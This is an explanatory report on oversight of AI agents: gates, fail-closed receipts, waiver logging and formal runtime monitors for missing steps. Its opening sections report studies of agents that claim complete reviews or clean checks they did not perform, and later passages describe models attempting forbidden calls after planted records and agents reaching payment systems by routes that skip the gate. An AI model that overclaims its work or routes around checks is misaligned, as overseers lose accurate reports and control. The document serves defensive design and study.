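An omission is harder to catch when the agent reports the step as done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and say how they had scoped the review. The five scenarios included a security audit and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Across 12 models, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The measure was lenient because a file counted as read if a single distinctive line from it appeared in the model's context.

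In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Together, these misleading reports ranged from 59.0% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. They could hide real problems, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thoroughness, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

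The rate was lower in ordinary coding sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. It also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, and 3.8% misreported whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Agents may therefore overstate real work more often than they invent checks, although users may be less likely to notice and challenge an invented check.

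In one of the 6.2%, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output line that gives the number of files checked, which appears whether or not there are errors. The agent then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

False claims are easier to find when the detector has both the report and the trace. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model given only a simple request found 59.7%. The detector can check a specific claim against the trace, but it has no claim to start from when the agent omits a step and never mentions it.

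### Keeping a rule in view or moving it into code

Written instructions are still useful. They take almost no effort to add, and they can express rules that depend on judgment. Keeping customer secrets out of a log, for example, requires deciding what counts as a secret. The shop might also want its agent to consult a person when a customer's story doesn't make sense, and no field in a refund request records whether it does. Models often follow such instructions, too. The email agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions while the original instruction was in its context.

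Important rules can also be stored outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which they added back after compaction. The list retained 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the setting, compared with 1.1% to 11.6% for the summaries alone. They then gave a model questions with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the rule. The model chose the compliant answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to chance, and 93.4% to 96.3% of the time when the list was added.

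Pinning a rule this way makes the model more likely to follow it but doesn't enforce it. When the team restated the email instruction in the first message after compaction, sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. Shah and Kathrotia propose a further safeguard as part of a wider design for recording how information moves through a harness. A model would check whether each pinned rule is still in the summary, and ordinary code would block or repair the summary if one is missing.

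The $500 rule needs no judgment because the amount is a field in the tool call. A permission rule that required approval for every refund would give people 2,000 requests a day, but a short hook could read the amount and require approval only for the 200 large ones. *HASTE* (2026) describes automatically generated harnesses with a similar split, where the prompt gives general safety principles and code makes the agent read the relevant state before it changes anything. A hook for the $500 rule could still break, but the shop could set it to fail closed, which it can't do with a sentence in a prompt.

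## The case for stopping the action when a check cannot run

The main argument for failing closed is that a missing check then stops the action, which people notice without reading a log. The shop's customers, for example, would notice if refunds stopped.

The argument gets stronger the longer a fault can go unnoticed. The longest unnoticed fault Wu found lasted 60 days. If the shop's policy check, which rejects about 20 requests a day, failed open for that long, the shop would pay about 1,200 bad refunds. A check that failed closed would be very unlikely to stay broken that long, because the shop would pay no refunds until it was fixed.

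A fail-closed setting in the harness works only if the harness recognizes the failure. Cursor, for example, sometimes lost a hook's refusal and so ran the command. In a stricter design, the component that carries out the action does nothing until it has proof that the gate ran and approved the action. If the gate crashes, times out or never starts, or if its answer is lost, no proof arrives and the action doesn't go ahead.

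### Anderson's reference monitor

The idea is older than AI agents. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a "reference monitor", a component that controls programs' access to resources. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) applies the idea to agents and says that such a monitor mediates all access to protected resources, always runs, resists tampering and is simple enough to verify. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, which is the principle behind failing closed.

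The important requirement for silent skips is that the monitor always runs. A gate that runs on only nine calls in ten doesn't meet this requirement, even if it judges those nine correctly. A hook in Claude Code or Cursor doesn't meet it under the default settings either, because the harness carries on if the hook fails to start.

In an agent system, the monitor must also run outside the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) compares two uses of a permission token, a signed piece of data that authorizes risky tool calls. In the first, the prompt states that such calls need a token, but the model can ignore it. In the second, the software that runs the tools blocks any risky call without a valid token.

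The researchers also put a forged record in the context to see whether models would attempt a forbidden call. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 did so every time. The external check blocked every attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 never made the call, so its trials didn't test the check. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the external check works the same way however often the model tries.

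### How a signed receipt works

Several designs from 2026 use a signed receipt as the proof. The steps below combine features of Fernandez's protocol and *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for fast permission checks, and apply them to the $640 refund:

1. The agent requests a refund of $640 on order 88213, and the harness passes the request to the gate.
2. The gate runs the policy check. If the refund passes, the gate computes a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order number, the amount or any other argument.
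3. The gate writes a receipt with the hash, its decision, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number it never uses again. It signs the receipt with a key that the agent doesn't have.
4. The executor, the component that can actually move the money, receives the request and the receipt. It computes the hash again from the request it is about to carry out and compares it with the one in the receipt.
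5. The executor verifies the signature, the expiry time and the nonce. In a single database transaction, it marks the nonce as used and saves the receipt.
6. The executor sends the refund to the payment processor.

A simple `approved=true` flag would be much weaker. It doesn't identify which action the gate approved, so faulty software could copy it from one request to the next. The hash ties the receipt to one action, and the database transaction ensures that only one agent succeeds if two present the same receipt at once. In a test reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the executor rejected all 452 tokens presented a second time. But the test ran in a single process, so it doesn't show that executors on different machines would agree on which tokens were used.

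| What happened | What the executor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gate crashed, timed out or never started | no receipt | the refund stops |
| The amount changed from $64 to $640 after the check | a hash that doesn't match | the refund stops |
| The harness sent a completed refund again | a used nonce | the second refund stops |
| The gate's scanner failed, and the gate read the empty result as clean | a valid receipt | the refund goes out |
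| Another program called the payment processor directly | nothing, because the request never reached it | the refund goes out |

The fourth row shows the same fault as in Rajiv's case, in a new setting. A receipt proves that the gate issued a decision, but not that the scan behind the decision worked. The gate therefore needs something like Rajiv's success marker before it signs a receipt.

A matching hash can also mislead if an argument is a name that can come to refer to something else. Suppose the request is to refund "the customer's default card", and the customer changes that card after the check. The request's text is the same, so the hash matches, but the money goes to a different card. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZTAC that identifies the actual object before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches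 that object.

Single-use receipts also have a drawback. If the payment processor fails just after the executor marks the nonce as used, the customer has no refund and the agent needs a new receipt. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agent permissions, makes a similar tradeoff by counting an attempt against the agent's quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. Requiring a new receipt is sensible for refunds because a retry with the old one could pay the customer twice.

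Some papers use "receipt" for a record made after the action. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs a receipt after a tool runs, which exposes reports of tool calls that never happened. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the agent's request signs a receipt after it acts or refuses. These receipts are good evidence of what the agent did, but they don't show that a gate such as the refund check ran first.

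### The same rule for software releases

In-toto, a tool that Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, already works this way for software releases. It protects the steps between writing a program and delivering it to users. The project's owner signs a list of required steps, such as building and testing, and names who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it. Before anyone installs the release, a verifier compares the records with the list and rejects the release if a required step has no record.

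A skipped test stops the release under in-toto, whereas GitHub's merge rule counts a skipped job as a success. A software release can usually wait an hour while someone finds out why the test record is missing, but an agent that issues 2,000 refunds a day has less time to wait.

### What the Aegis tests measured

A gate on every action would be impractical if it were slow or often wrong. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested for both problems with a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. A developer adds a line of code that changes the libraries the agent uses to call its model. Each tool call then goes to a gateway, and the agent pauses until the gateway responds.

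The gateway extracts all the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns associated with known attacks and leaks, and applies the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. If the arguments are too deeply nested to read in full, the gateway treats the call as suspicious.

In the tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and raised a false alarm on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model often takes one to thirty seconds to reply, so users would hardly notice the delay.

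The 48 out of 48 partly reflects the choice of attacks, because the researchers curated them from documented techniques and Aegis looks for patterns of known techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants. All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack, so an agent that writes many such queries would trigger more false alarms. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite the results in *Auditable Agents* as evidence that such gates are practical, but they note that they built the tools themselves and that independent replication would strengthen the case.

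The tests also did not cover an offline gateway, which is the situation that matters most here. They measured attacks, false alarms and delay only while the gateway was running. The measured delay seems typical of such gates, or even high. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports an average of about 174 microseconds per request for its full set of checks, which also run outside the model. Delay is therefore a weak objection to checking every action, at least when code does the checking.

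### An invariant that assumes there is no bypass

The Agent Control Protocol makes failing closed part of its central rule. Fernandez states the rule as an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times:

$$\text{Execute} \Rightarrow \text{ValidIdentity} \land \text{ValidCapability} \land \text{ValidDelegationChain} \land \text{AcceptableRisk}$$

The protocol allows an action only if the agent is who it claims to be, it has permission for the action, any agent that passed on that permission was entitled to do so, and the risk score is acceptable. The protocol also denies the action if a component that checks these conditions breaks.

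An approved action gets an execution token that works much like the receipt above. It expires quickly, covers one action on one resource, and can be used only once. If the protocol can't write the approval to its audit log, it treats the token as never issued, so an action can't go ahead on an unrecorded approval.

Fernandez writes that the monitor is always invoked, with "no bypass path", and supports the design with a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can explore their possible states. The basic model has two agents, four kinds of permission, three kinds of resource and up to five requests. At each step, an agent makes a request, and the model computes a risk score and logs the decision. The program confirmed that every approved request had a low enough score and that log entries never changed or disappeared.

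A larger model adds repeated requests and cooldowns, periods in which the protocol denies all of an agent's requests. With one agent, the program explored about 3.1 million distinct states and found no violations. With two agents, it found no violations of the safety rules in about 4.3 billion states, but it ran out of disk space before it finished.

These results don't rule out agents bypassing the monitor. The only step in the basic model is evaluating a request, so no agent in it can act without asking, and the program could not have found a bypass. The model also omits parts of the real risk score, such as whether a request comes from outside the company's network. Fernandez carefully avoids the phrase "formally verified" and refers instead to selected properties checked under stated assumptions.

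The "no bypass" assumption can fail, depending on how an operator installs the protocol. Fernandez's sample code for agent frameworks puts a wrapper around a tool. The wrapper requests a decision from the protocol's server and runs the tool only if the response is "approved". A tool that the developer forgot to wrap would run without this check.

### What stoppages cost

People who prefer to fail open think a gate is useful while it works, but that the product should not depend on it to run. They argue that most actions are harmless and the gate would have let them through anyway. They also argue that if every gate can stop the agent, a small fault in one of them causes an outage for customers.

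*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a gate for agents that work in financial markets. The gate accepts an action only with a valid receipt. The paper proves soundness, meaning that no action goes ahead without authority, but it doesn't prove liveness, meaning that the system eventually does something useful. It concedes that the gate may admit no actions under lasting stress.

The cost is easy to estimate for the online shop. Suppose every refund has to pass five gates in series, each of them available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are available is:

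$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995$$

The pipeline stops the remaining 0.5%, about 10 of the 2,000 daily refunds. If a shared server causes all the gates' failures, they fail together and the number falls to about two. Outages may also be unevenly spread over the month. Ten refunds a day is about 300 a month, and a single outage of about three and a half hours could stop all 300.

If the gates fail open, ten refunds a day go out without a full set of checks. The policy check normally rejects about 1% of requests, so if the other four checks have similar rejection rates, about one bad refund would get through every ten days. For small refunds, most shops would probably prefer that to ten annoyed customers a day.

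But this comparison assumes that the gates are available 99.9% of the time, which requires someone to notice each outage and repair it quickly. When a gate fails closed, the stoppage alerts people, but if it fails open without an alert, an outage could last for weeks and the estimate of one bad refund every ten days would no longer hold. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the operator has another way to find out that the gate is down.

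### Gates that block too much

Even a gate that never breaks can stop legitimate work, and operators may respond by switching it off. One of the gates tested in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) drew up a plan for each task and allowed only the tools in that plan. The plans covered 91.5% of the calls that agents made in runs without attacks, but because a task involves several calls, about 15% of those runs needed at least one tool that was missing from the plan. The gate blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks.

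Fernandez found a similar problem in an earlier version of the Agent Control Protocol. Eleven harmless requests to read public data raised an agent's risk score enough that the protocol denied a later transfer it would otherwise have sent to a person for review. A newer version fixed this by counting requests separately for each kind of action and resource.

In another of Fernandez's demonstrations, planted instructions led the agent to request two fraudulent transfers, and the protocol denied both. It then denied a legitimate $50 transfer because the demonstration put all transfers in the strictest class. That third denial locked the agent out for five minutes.

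The evidence that operators then switch such gates off is mostly anecdotal. The complaint about Cursor blocking actions after a `null` answer, for example, came from a single user. The worry is still reasonable, because once an operator removes the receipt requirement, the pipeline has neither the check nor the stoppage that would have revealed that the check was missing.

### Stopping fewer actions and holding the rest

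The usual reply is that an operator can decide whether a missing check should stop an action based on how harmful and hard to reverse the action is. If the shop failed closed only for the 200 refunds above $500, the five gates would stop about one refund a day. The other nine refunds with a missing check would go out with a note saying so.

A lighter rule often suits actions that only read data. In the most thorough design tested in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, 44% of the false alarms came from local reads, such as looking up the messages in a channel. When these reads were exempted, the share of harmless tasks that the gate blocked fell by 7.9 percentage points.

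A tool's name often isn't enough to judge the harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), about agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run. Most values are routine, but zero shuts the service down. A rule based on harm therefore has to check the arguments, just as the shop's rule checks the amount.

A stopped action can also wait in a queue. If a gate is down for five minutes, the shop can hold the affected refunds and process them when the gate recovers, so most customers would notice only a short delay. The gate should check each refund when it leaves the queue, since an employee may have paid the customer in the meantime. Queuing works less well for actions that lose their value quickly, such as a trade at the current price.

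Two papers describe ways to hold an action without simply refusing it. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the system never treats uncertainty as permission. When information is missing or outdated, it returns "indeterminate" or "reauthorize" with a reason, and the operator can then find better information or ask a person for approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends pairing every tool that acts with one that only proposes. The agent writes up the change, and a separate system applies it and keeps a history so that people can undo it.

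A person needs a way to override the gate in an emergency. The override should record who used it, why, and when it expires, so that the missing check is a recorded waiver rather than a silent skip. If the system uses signed receipts, a supervisor could sign a special one stating that the check did not run, and the executor could still require a receipt for every action. *Context Is Not Authority* is similarly strict about fallbacks. It requires operators to declare any downgrade or handoff separately, and each one must pass its own gate.

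Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, shows that such mixed rules can work. Before it accepts a change, Kubernetes can consult outside services called admission webhooks, each of which has a failure policy. With `Fail`, Kubernetes rejects the change if the webhook is unreachable or times out. With `Ignore`, it lets the change continue. `Fail` is the default in the current version of the interface. An operator can keep that setting for a security rule and choose `Ignore` for a webhook that only adds labels.

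Failing closed can prevent recovery. In Kubernetes, a webhook that runs on the same servers it protects can block the changes needed to restart it. The broken Bash hook in Claude Code caused a small version of this problem when it kept the agent from opening the file with the mistake. Operators have to exempt whatever the gate needs to recover, or keep a way to repair it that doesn't depend on the gate.

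### Actions that never reach the executor

Kubernetes can apply its failure policies reliably because changes to the system normally pass through a central interface. But agents often have several routes to the same result. The refund agent might be able to reach the payment processor through a refund tool, a command line or a browser.

A receipt only helps on routes where an executor requires one. If the agent writes a script that calls the payment processor with a saved password, the refund goes out without a receipt, and the gate's log has no entry. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't protect against calls made outside the libraries it has changed. The guarantees in *Agenra* likewise depend on every relevant action passing through a point in its model.

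The operator can close many of these routes by taking the password away from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway with two modes. By default, the gateway only returns a decision, and the harness has to enforce it. In the other mode, the gateway obtains the credentials for a call only after authorizing it, then forwards the call itself. If the shop used the second mode and made the payment processor's password available only to the gateway, the agent's script would have no password to log in with.

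Operators can also filter outgoing requests where the agent's computer connects to the network. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes work based on the observation that most of an agent's lasting effects require such a request. The filter can catch requests that missed the check on tool calls, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a local file, which needs no network.

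Some omissions remain even if every action passes through an executor. *Agenra* points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy. If the shop's policy requires approval for large refunds but doesn't mention store credit, the gate will sign a valid receipt for $640 in credit that no person approved.

An executor also has nothing to stop when the missing step is itself an action. Suppose the shop requires the agent to email every customer after a refund. If the agent never sends the email, the executor never receives a request that it could block for lacking a receipt. The harness could keep the agent from finishing until it has sent the email, much as SkillSentry does for missing steps. This requires a rule about the order of events in the whole run, which a receipt for a single action can't express.

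## The case for letting the action through and recording the skip

Operators usually have a good reason to waive a check, so blocking every unchecked action would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Operators could instead decide which actions may skip a check, but the pipeline must record every skip where later readers can see it.

### Why working systems need waivers

A gate strict enough to catch every dangerous action tends to block many harmless ones too. *Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage* (Potluri, 2026) gives an example from an agent that manages cloud servers. A single filter, tuned to miss nothing dangerous, wrongly blocked 40% of 100 test requests, including requests to list resources. Adding a bypass for read-only actions and test environments cut this to 18%, live data about which servers were in test environments cut it to 8%, and a longer allowlist cut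 it to 1%.

Two of those three changes were waivers, and the agent would have been unusable without them. But this evidence comes from one engineer's tests of one system. According to Potluri's summary, the finished system caught every dangerous action, but the results table shows that it missed three.

Many products have built-in waivers. eesel AI, which sells customer-service agents, lets a shop set refunds to "Auto", "Needs approval" or "Disabled". GitHub (2026) describes a confidence threshold for agents that edit issues (a project's listed bugs and tasks). Changes above the threshold apply automatically, and the rest wait for a person. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes saving a user's approvals in a file, because asking again every session slows people down without making a tool they already trust safer.

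Supporters of recording can oppose some waivers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises against approving all future operations of a given type without limiting their parameters, because doing so effectively removes human oversight of those operations. People who disagree about where to set such limits can still agree that the log should show when someone used a waiver.

A record also helps settle that disagreement. Suppose the online shop waives its policy check for long-standing customers, who account for 600 of its 2,000 daily refunds. If the log marks those 600, the shop can run the check on them overnight and count how many it would have rejected. A count near zero supports the waiver, while a count of 20 suggests the shop should narrow it. Without the marks, the shop could recheck all 2,000 refunds but still wouldn't know which bad ones the waiver had let through.

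### Comparing a run with the check on and a run with it off

In August 2026, a developer who works on agent monitoring proposed a test for whether waiving a check leaves a trace. A tester runs the system once with the check on and once with it off, then compares the outputs. If they are the same, nobody reading them later can tell whether the check ran.

The test works best with an input that the check would pass. If the shop used a refund that the check would block, the two runs would differ anyway, because only one would pay the customer. With a valid $40 refund, the money goes out both times, and only a record of the check can distinguish the runs. An agent's wording may vary from run to run, so the tester should compare the decision records rather than the whole traces.

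The developer applied this test to retire.js, a program that scans web projects for JavaScript libraries with known vulnerabilities. Retire.js downloads its list of vulnerabilities from a server and normally validates the server's certificate to confirm that the list comes from the right place. The `--insecure` option turns that validation off. GitLab's *Add support for self signed or insecure certs* explains that the option exists because GitLab wanted its scanner to work with servers that had self-signed certificates, which normal validation rejects.

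Scans with and without validation produced identical reports. If someone had tampered with the list and removed a vulnerability, the report would not have shown readers that the list was less trustworthy than usual. The developer raised this as issue 615. The maintainer first rejected it because the option was an intentional feature, but accepted it once the developer described the problem as two different runs producing the same output.

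Retire.js' *Changelog* shows the fix in two steps. Version 5.5.0 added the sources of the vulnerability list to the reports. Version 5.6.0 added a mark for ignored certificate errors to reports in JSON and CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components. Users can still choose to ignore those errors with `--insecure`.

The maintainer put the mark in the report files and left the on-screen output alone. The person at the screen chose the option and knows about it, but the report may go to people who didn't run the scan. The same reasoning applies to agents. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes an "Always Allow" mode in which a tool runs without prompting the user. That is harmless if the log still records which rule allowed the call. In the shop's case, the mark should be in the refund records that the finance team receives, since the team may never see the agent's transcript.

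The fix has a small weakness because the CycloneDX entry appears only when someone used `--insecure`. A missing entry could mean that validation was on or that the report came from a version before 5.6.0, so a reader has to know the version before concluding that validation was on.

The second case involved an AI assistant in Langfuse, a product that records what AI applications do. According to Langfuse, the assistant asks for approval before it changes data, but a user can choose "Always approve" to let a tool run without asking again in that conversation. The software could also approve calls automatically based on a prefix, an allowlist or a role policy, and the code that did this logged nothing. A reader of the trace therefore couldn't tell whether a person or a policy had approved a call.

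The developer's pull request, number 16372, added an approval source to each tool call in the trace. This field records whether a person approved the call, an earlier authorization in the same conversation covered it, or a policy approved it automatically. Langfuse merged the change within nineteen minutes and released it in version 4.18.0. Automatic approvals work as before, and the developer published a script to confirm this by running each of the eight decision paths in the old and new releases.

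These cases show that a project can add a record quickly without first settling whether its waivers are justified. They don't show how common the gap is, because the same developer found both and discloses a professional interest in agent monitoring. The test covers only the switches the tester knows about. To find out whether a crash leaves a record, the tester would have to break the gate on purpose and compare a third run.

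### A decision record for one refund

A useful decision record has to distinguish more than "approved" and "not approved". Suppose a shop lets small refunds through when its policy check is down. For a $40 refund, each of the shop's gates could have one of six results.

| Value | What happened | Does this gate let the refund through? | With only an `approved` field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | The gate ran and found no problem | yes | `true` |
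| Blocked | The gate ran and refused the refund | no | `false` |
| Waived | The rules require the check, but an exception excused this refund | yes | `true` |
| Timed out | The gate started but didn't answer in time | yes | `true` |
| Errored | The gate crashed or couldn't start | yes | `true` |
| Not applicable | The rules don't require this check for this refund | yes | `true` |

A single field that reads `approved: true` could therefore stand for any of five results, and only one of them means that the gate examined the refund. It also doesn't show who approved the action. The full record for a refund during an outage might look like this:

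| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | refund, order 88307, $40.00 |
| Policy check | timed out after 2 seconds |
| Person's approval | not applicable, amount below $500 |
| Approval source | standing rule: small refunds continue during an outage |
| Rule version | refund policy, version 14 |
| Owner and expiry of the standing rule | head of payments; December 31, 2026 |
| Outcome | refund sent |

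The approval source would differ if an employee had approved this refund, or had approved all small refunds earlier in the session. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, recommends that approval records also show when the person decided, when the approval expires, and which steps ran or were skipped.

The rule version matters because rules change. Suppose the shop raises the amount above which a refund needs a person's approval from $500 to $1,000. A $640 refund without approval would be a skipped check under the old rule but normal under the new one. Kubernetes records which level and version of its pod security policy it enforced. But Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* gives `restricted:latest` as an example, and "latest" can mean different rules in different years, so an auditor would need to find out which version was current at the time.

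Flowable's *Guardrails* describes how the business process automation platform logs every guardrail evaluation, including the content, the result and any reason for failure. If an operator chooses "Log warning", the agent continues after a violation as if the guardrail had passed, but the history still shows the failure.

Flowable also stops evaluating guardrails at the first violation, and the documentation makes no exception for "Log warning". If the product behaves as documented, a guardrail that only logs a warning could keep a stricter one later in the list from running. The history would contain an accurate entry for the first guardrail and none for the second. A complete record would need an entry for every required gate, with a reason if the gate didn't run.

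### How Envoy and Kubernetes mark a skipped check

Server software had to solve this problem before agents did. Envoy, a proxy that passes requests between services, can ask an outside service whether to allow each request. Envoy's *External Authorization* lists separate counters for requests the service allowed, requests it denied, and errors in reaching it. Two more counters cover requests that went through unchecked. `disabled` counts those for which an operator had turned the check off, and `failure_mode_allowed` counts those Envoy let through after an error. Operators can therefore tell waivers from breakdowns.

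Counters give totals but don't identify individual requests. Envoy can mark each affected request with a header, a short label that travels with it. Higress' *External Authentication*, the documentation for a gateway built on Envoy, gives the header as `x-envoy-auth-failure-mode-allowed: true`. The gateway adds it when it lets a request through because the authorization service is unreachable or returns a server error. The receiving service can then log the missing check or block risky actions. As in retire.js, the mark reaches someone who didn't choose the setting. The header is off by default, so an operator who allows requests through on failure has to turn it on separately.

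When Kubernetes exempts a program from its pod security rules, it can record in its audit log whether the exemption came from the user, the namespace (a named section of the system) or the runtime class (which selects how the program runs). Exemptions from admission webhooks are harder to see. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* includes an example in which certain users can skip a webhook in an emergency. Kubernetes writes an audit annotation each time it calls a webhook that can modify requests, but writes none when the webhook is skipped.

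The current list of audit annotations also has no entry for a webhook that failed open. Kubernetes may still write one, but an operator can't rely on the list to find it. The failure appears in the ordinary server log. Red Hat's *OpenShift 4*, a support article about a product based on Kubernetes, reproduces lines from March 2025 that begin "Failed calling webhook, failing open". These lines name the webhook and show that it didn't answer within ten seconds, but they don't identify the change that went through without it. To find that change, an investigator would have to match the times against another log.

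In *Fail Open Mitigation*, Styra, which makes policy software for Kubernetes, recommends that webhooks covering all resources fail open, and that operators use Styra's monitoring to find anything that got in during a failure. Failing closed can cause outages. Venafi describes an unresponsive webhook that halted an upgrade and cut off service to all tenants. But Styra's approach depends on being able to find and correct a bad change afterwards, and the shop may not recover the money from a bad refund even if it finds the mistake the next morning.

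### When the gate can't record its own failure

A gate that crashes on startup can't write "errored" in the log, so a record that depends on the gate will be missing when the gate breaks. The usual solution is for the caller to write the record. The harness can detect that it tried to start a gate and received no answer, just as the Kubernetes server detected that its webhook had timed out.

The basic guard function from Arcjet, a security company, lets an action through if the guard can't evaluate the policy. The calling code can detect this with `hasFailedOpen()`, but the developer has to add that call. Without it, the program handles the failure like any other permission.

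The caller can record only the information it receives. Even a harness that kept perfect records would have logged "passed" for Rajiv's broken scanner and nothing for an action that bypassed the harness.

The logging can fail too. Red Hat's *Kube API Server Crashes on Audit Log Event* describes a bug, since fixed, in which a failed webhook could crash the Kubernetes server while it was writing an audit entry. The bug shows that a missing check and a missing record can have the same cause. If the shop's log is unavailable and the refund continues, the skip is silent. A strict version of the recording view could therefore let a refund continue without its policy check only if the harness saved a record of the skip. The Agent Control Protocol similarly stops an action when the record can't be saved.

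### Owners, expiry dates and waiver rates

A record changes nothing if nobody reads it, as happened with the thousands of hook failures recorded in Mercer's example. Each waiver has to have someone responsible for it and has to expire unless that person renews it. The expiry date forces a review even if nobody has looked at the log.

Retire.js lets users ignore a library or vulnerability and give a "justification" in a configuration file, but its documented examples have no field for an owner or an expiry date. In one example, the justification is that the project doesn't make external requests with jQuery, which might be true when someone writes it and false a year later.

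Routine waivers can also hide rare ones. If the shop waives 600 checks a day for long-standing customers, nobody will read all 600 entries. Suppose an engineer adds a temporary waiver to test the refund system and forgets to remove it, and the waiver lets one $450 refund through. The total rises only from 600 to 601. But if each decision record names the rule that waived the check, the shop can count waivers by rule. The report then shows 600 under the customer rule and one under a rule that finance has never seen, which is easy to notice.

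The waiver rate is useful for finding larger faults. If each of the 2,000 refunds has an independent 30% chance of qualifying for the customer waiver, the standard deviation of the daily count is:

$$\sqrt{2000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 20$$

Most days would then have between 560 and 640 waivers. If a fault in the customer database marked everyone as long-standing, the count would jump to 2,000. A fault that added only ten waivers a day would look like normal variation, so the shop would also need to check a random sample. An employee who reviewed 20 of the 600 each day would have about a 3% chance of finding one particular bad waiver. Rerunning the automated check on all 600 would be more thorough but would miss any fault the check can't detect.

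Potluri monitors a related number, the share of requests the system blocks, and raises an alarm if it falls below 70% in any five-minute window. That threshold might suit a test set full of dangerous requests, but the refund check normally rejects about 1%, so the alarm would go off constantly. Each operator has to set the expected rate from their own traffic and update it when the rules change.

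A low waiver rate can also mislead. If the shop changes its policy so that long-standing customers no longer need the check, the 600 daily entries change from "waived" to "not applicable". The waiver rate falls to zero, but the shop checks no more refunds than before. Reviewers therefore need to watch both counts and know who changed the rule and when.

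## The case for finding missing checks in the trace with formal rules

A count of waivers includes only the skips the pipeline recorded, so it would have missed Wu's 67 empty checks, which the software recorded as passes. People who prefer to detect missing checks from outside therefore give the list of required steps to a separate monitor. The monitor compares the list with the trace and raises an alarm if any are missing.

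*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent processed dashcam video for a driving system. The agent's instructions required it to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but it skipped the validation and used the estimate to mark moving objects. It then ran a format check on the result, which passed. Each tool call looked normal on its own. Li and colleagues point out that an agent could mistake the format check for the missing validation, so they want a separate program to decide whether the required step happened.

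### An obligation in words and in symbols

An obligation is a rule that one event must be preceded or followed by another, such as approval before deletion. A monitor needs a version of the rule that has only one possible meaning. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

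$$\square\,\forall a.\ \bigl(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

The square means "at every point in the trace", $\forall a$ means "for every action a", and the black diamond means "at some earlier time". In words: for every action a, if a is destructive, then a was approved at some earlier time. The monitor looks for breaches of this rule, which are destructive actions without an earlier approval:

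$$\text{destructive}(a)\land\neg\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)$$

A rule checker can find missing approvals by keeping a list of approvals as it reads the trace. When it reaches a destructive action, it searches the list for a matching approval and reports the action if there is none.

The strictness of the rule depends on what counts as a match. The loosest version accepts any approval earlier in the same run. For the online shop, this would let an approval for one customer's refund cover the next customer's too. A stricter version ties the approval to the same order, $o$, and the same amount, $m$:

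$$\square\,\forall o,m.\ \bigl(\text{refund}(o,m)\land m>500\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(o,m)\bigr)$$

The shop can also add a time limit, here 24 hours:

$$\square\,\forall o,m.\ \bigl(\text{refund}(o,m)\land m>500\rightarrow\blacklozenge_{[0,24]}\,\text{approved}(o,m)\bigr)$$

The full name of this notation is metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a rule can refer to any order or amount, and "metric" means it can include time limits.

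Suppose the agent now refunds $640 on order 88213. Whether the monitor reports a breach depends on the rule and on what the trace contains:

| Earlier approval in the trace | Any approval in the run | Same order and amount | Same order and amount, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | breach | breach | breach |
| Order 88190, $700, one hour earlier | passes | breach | breach |
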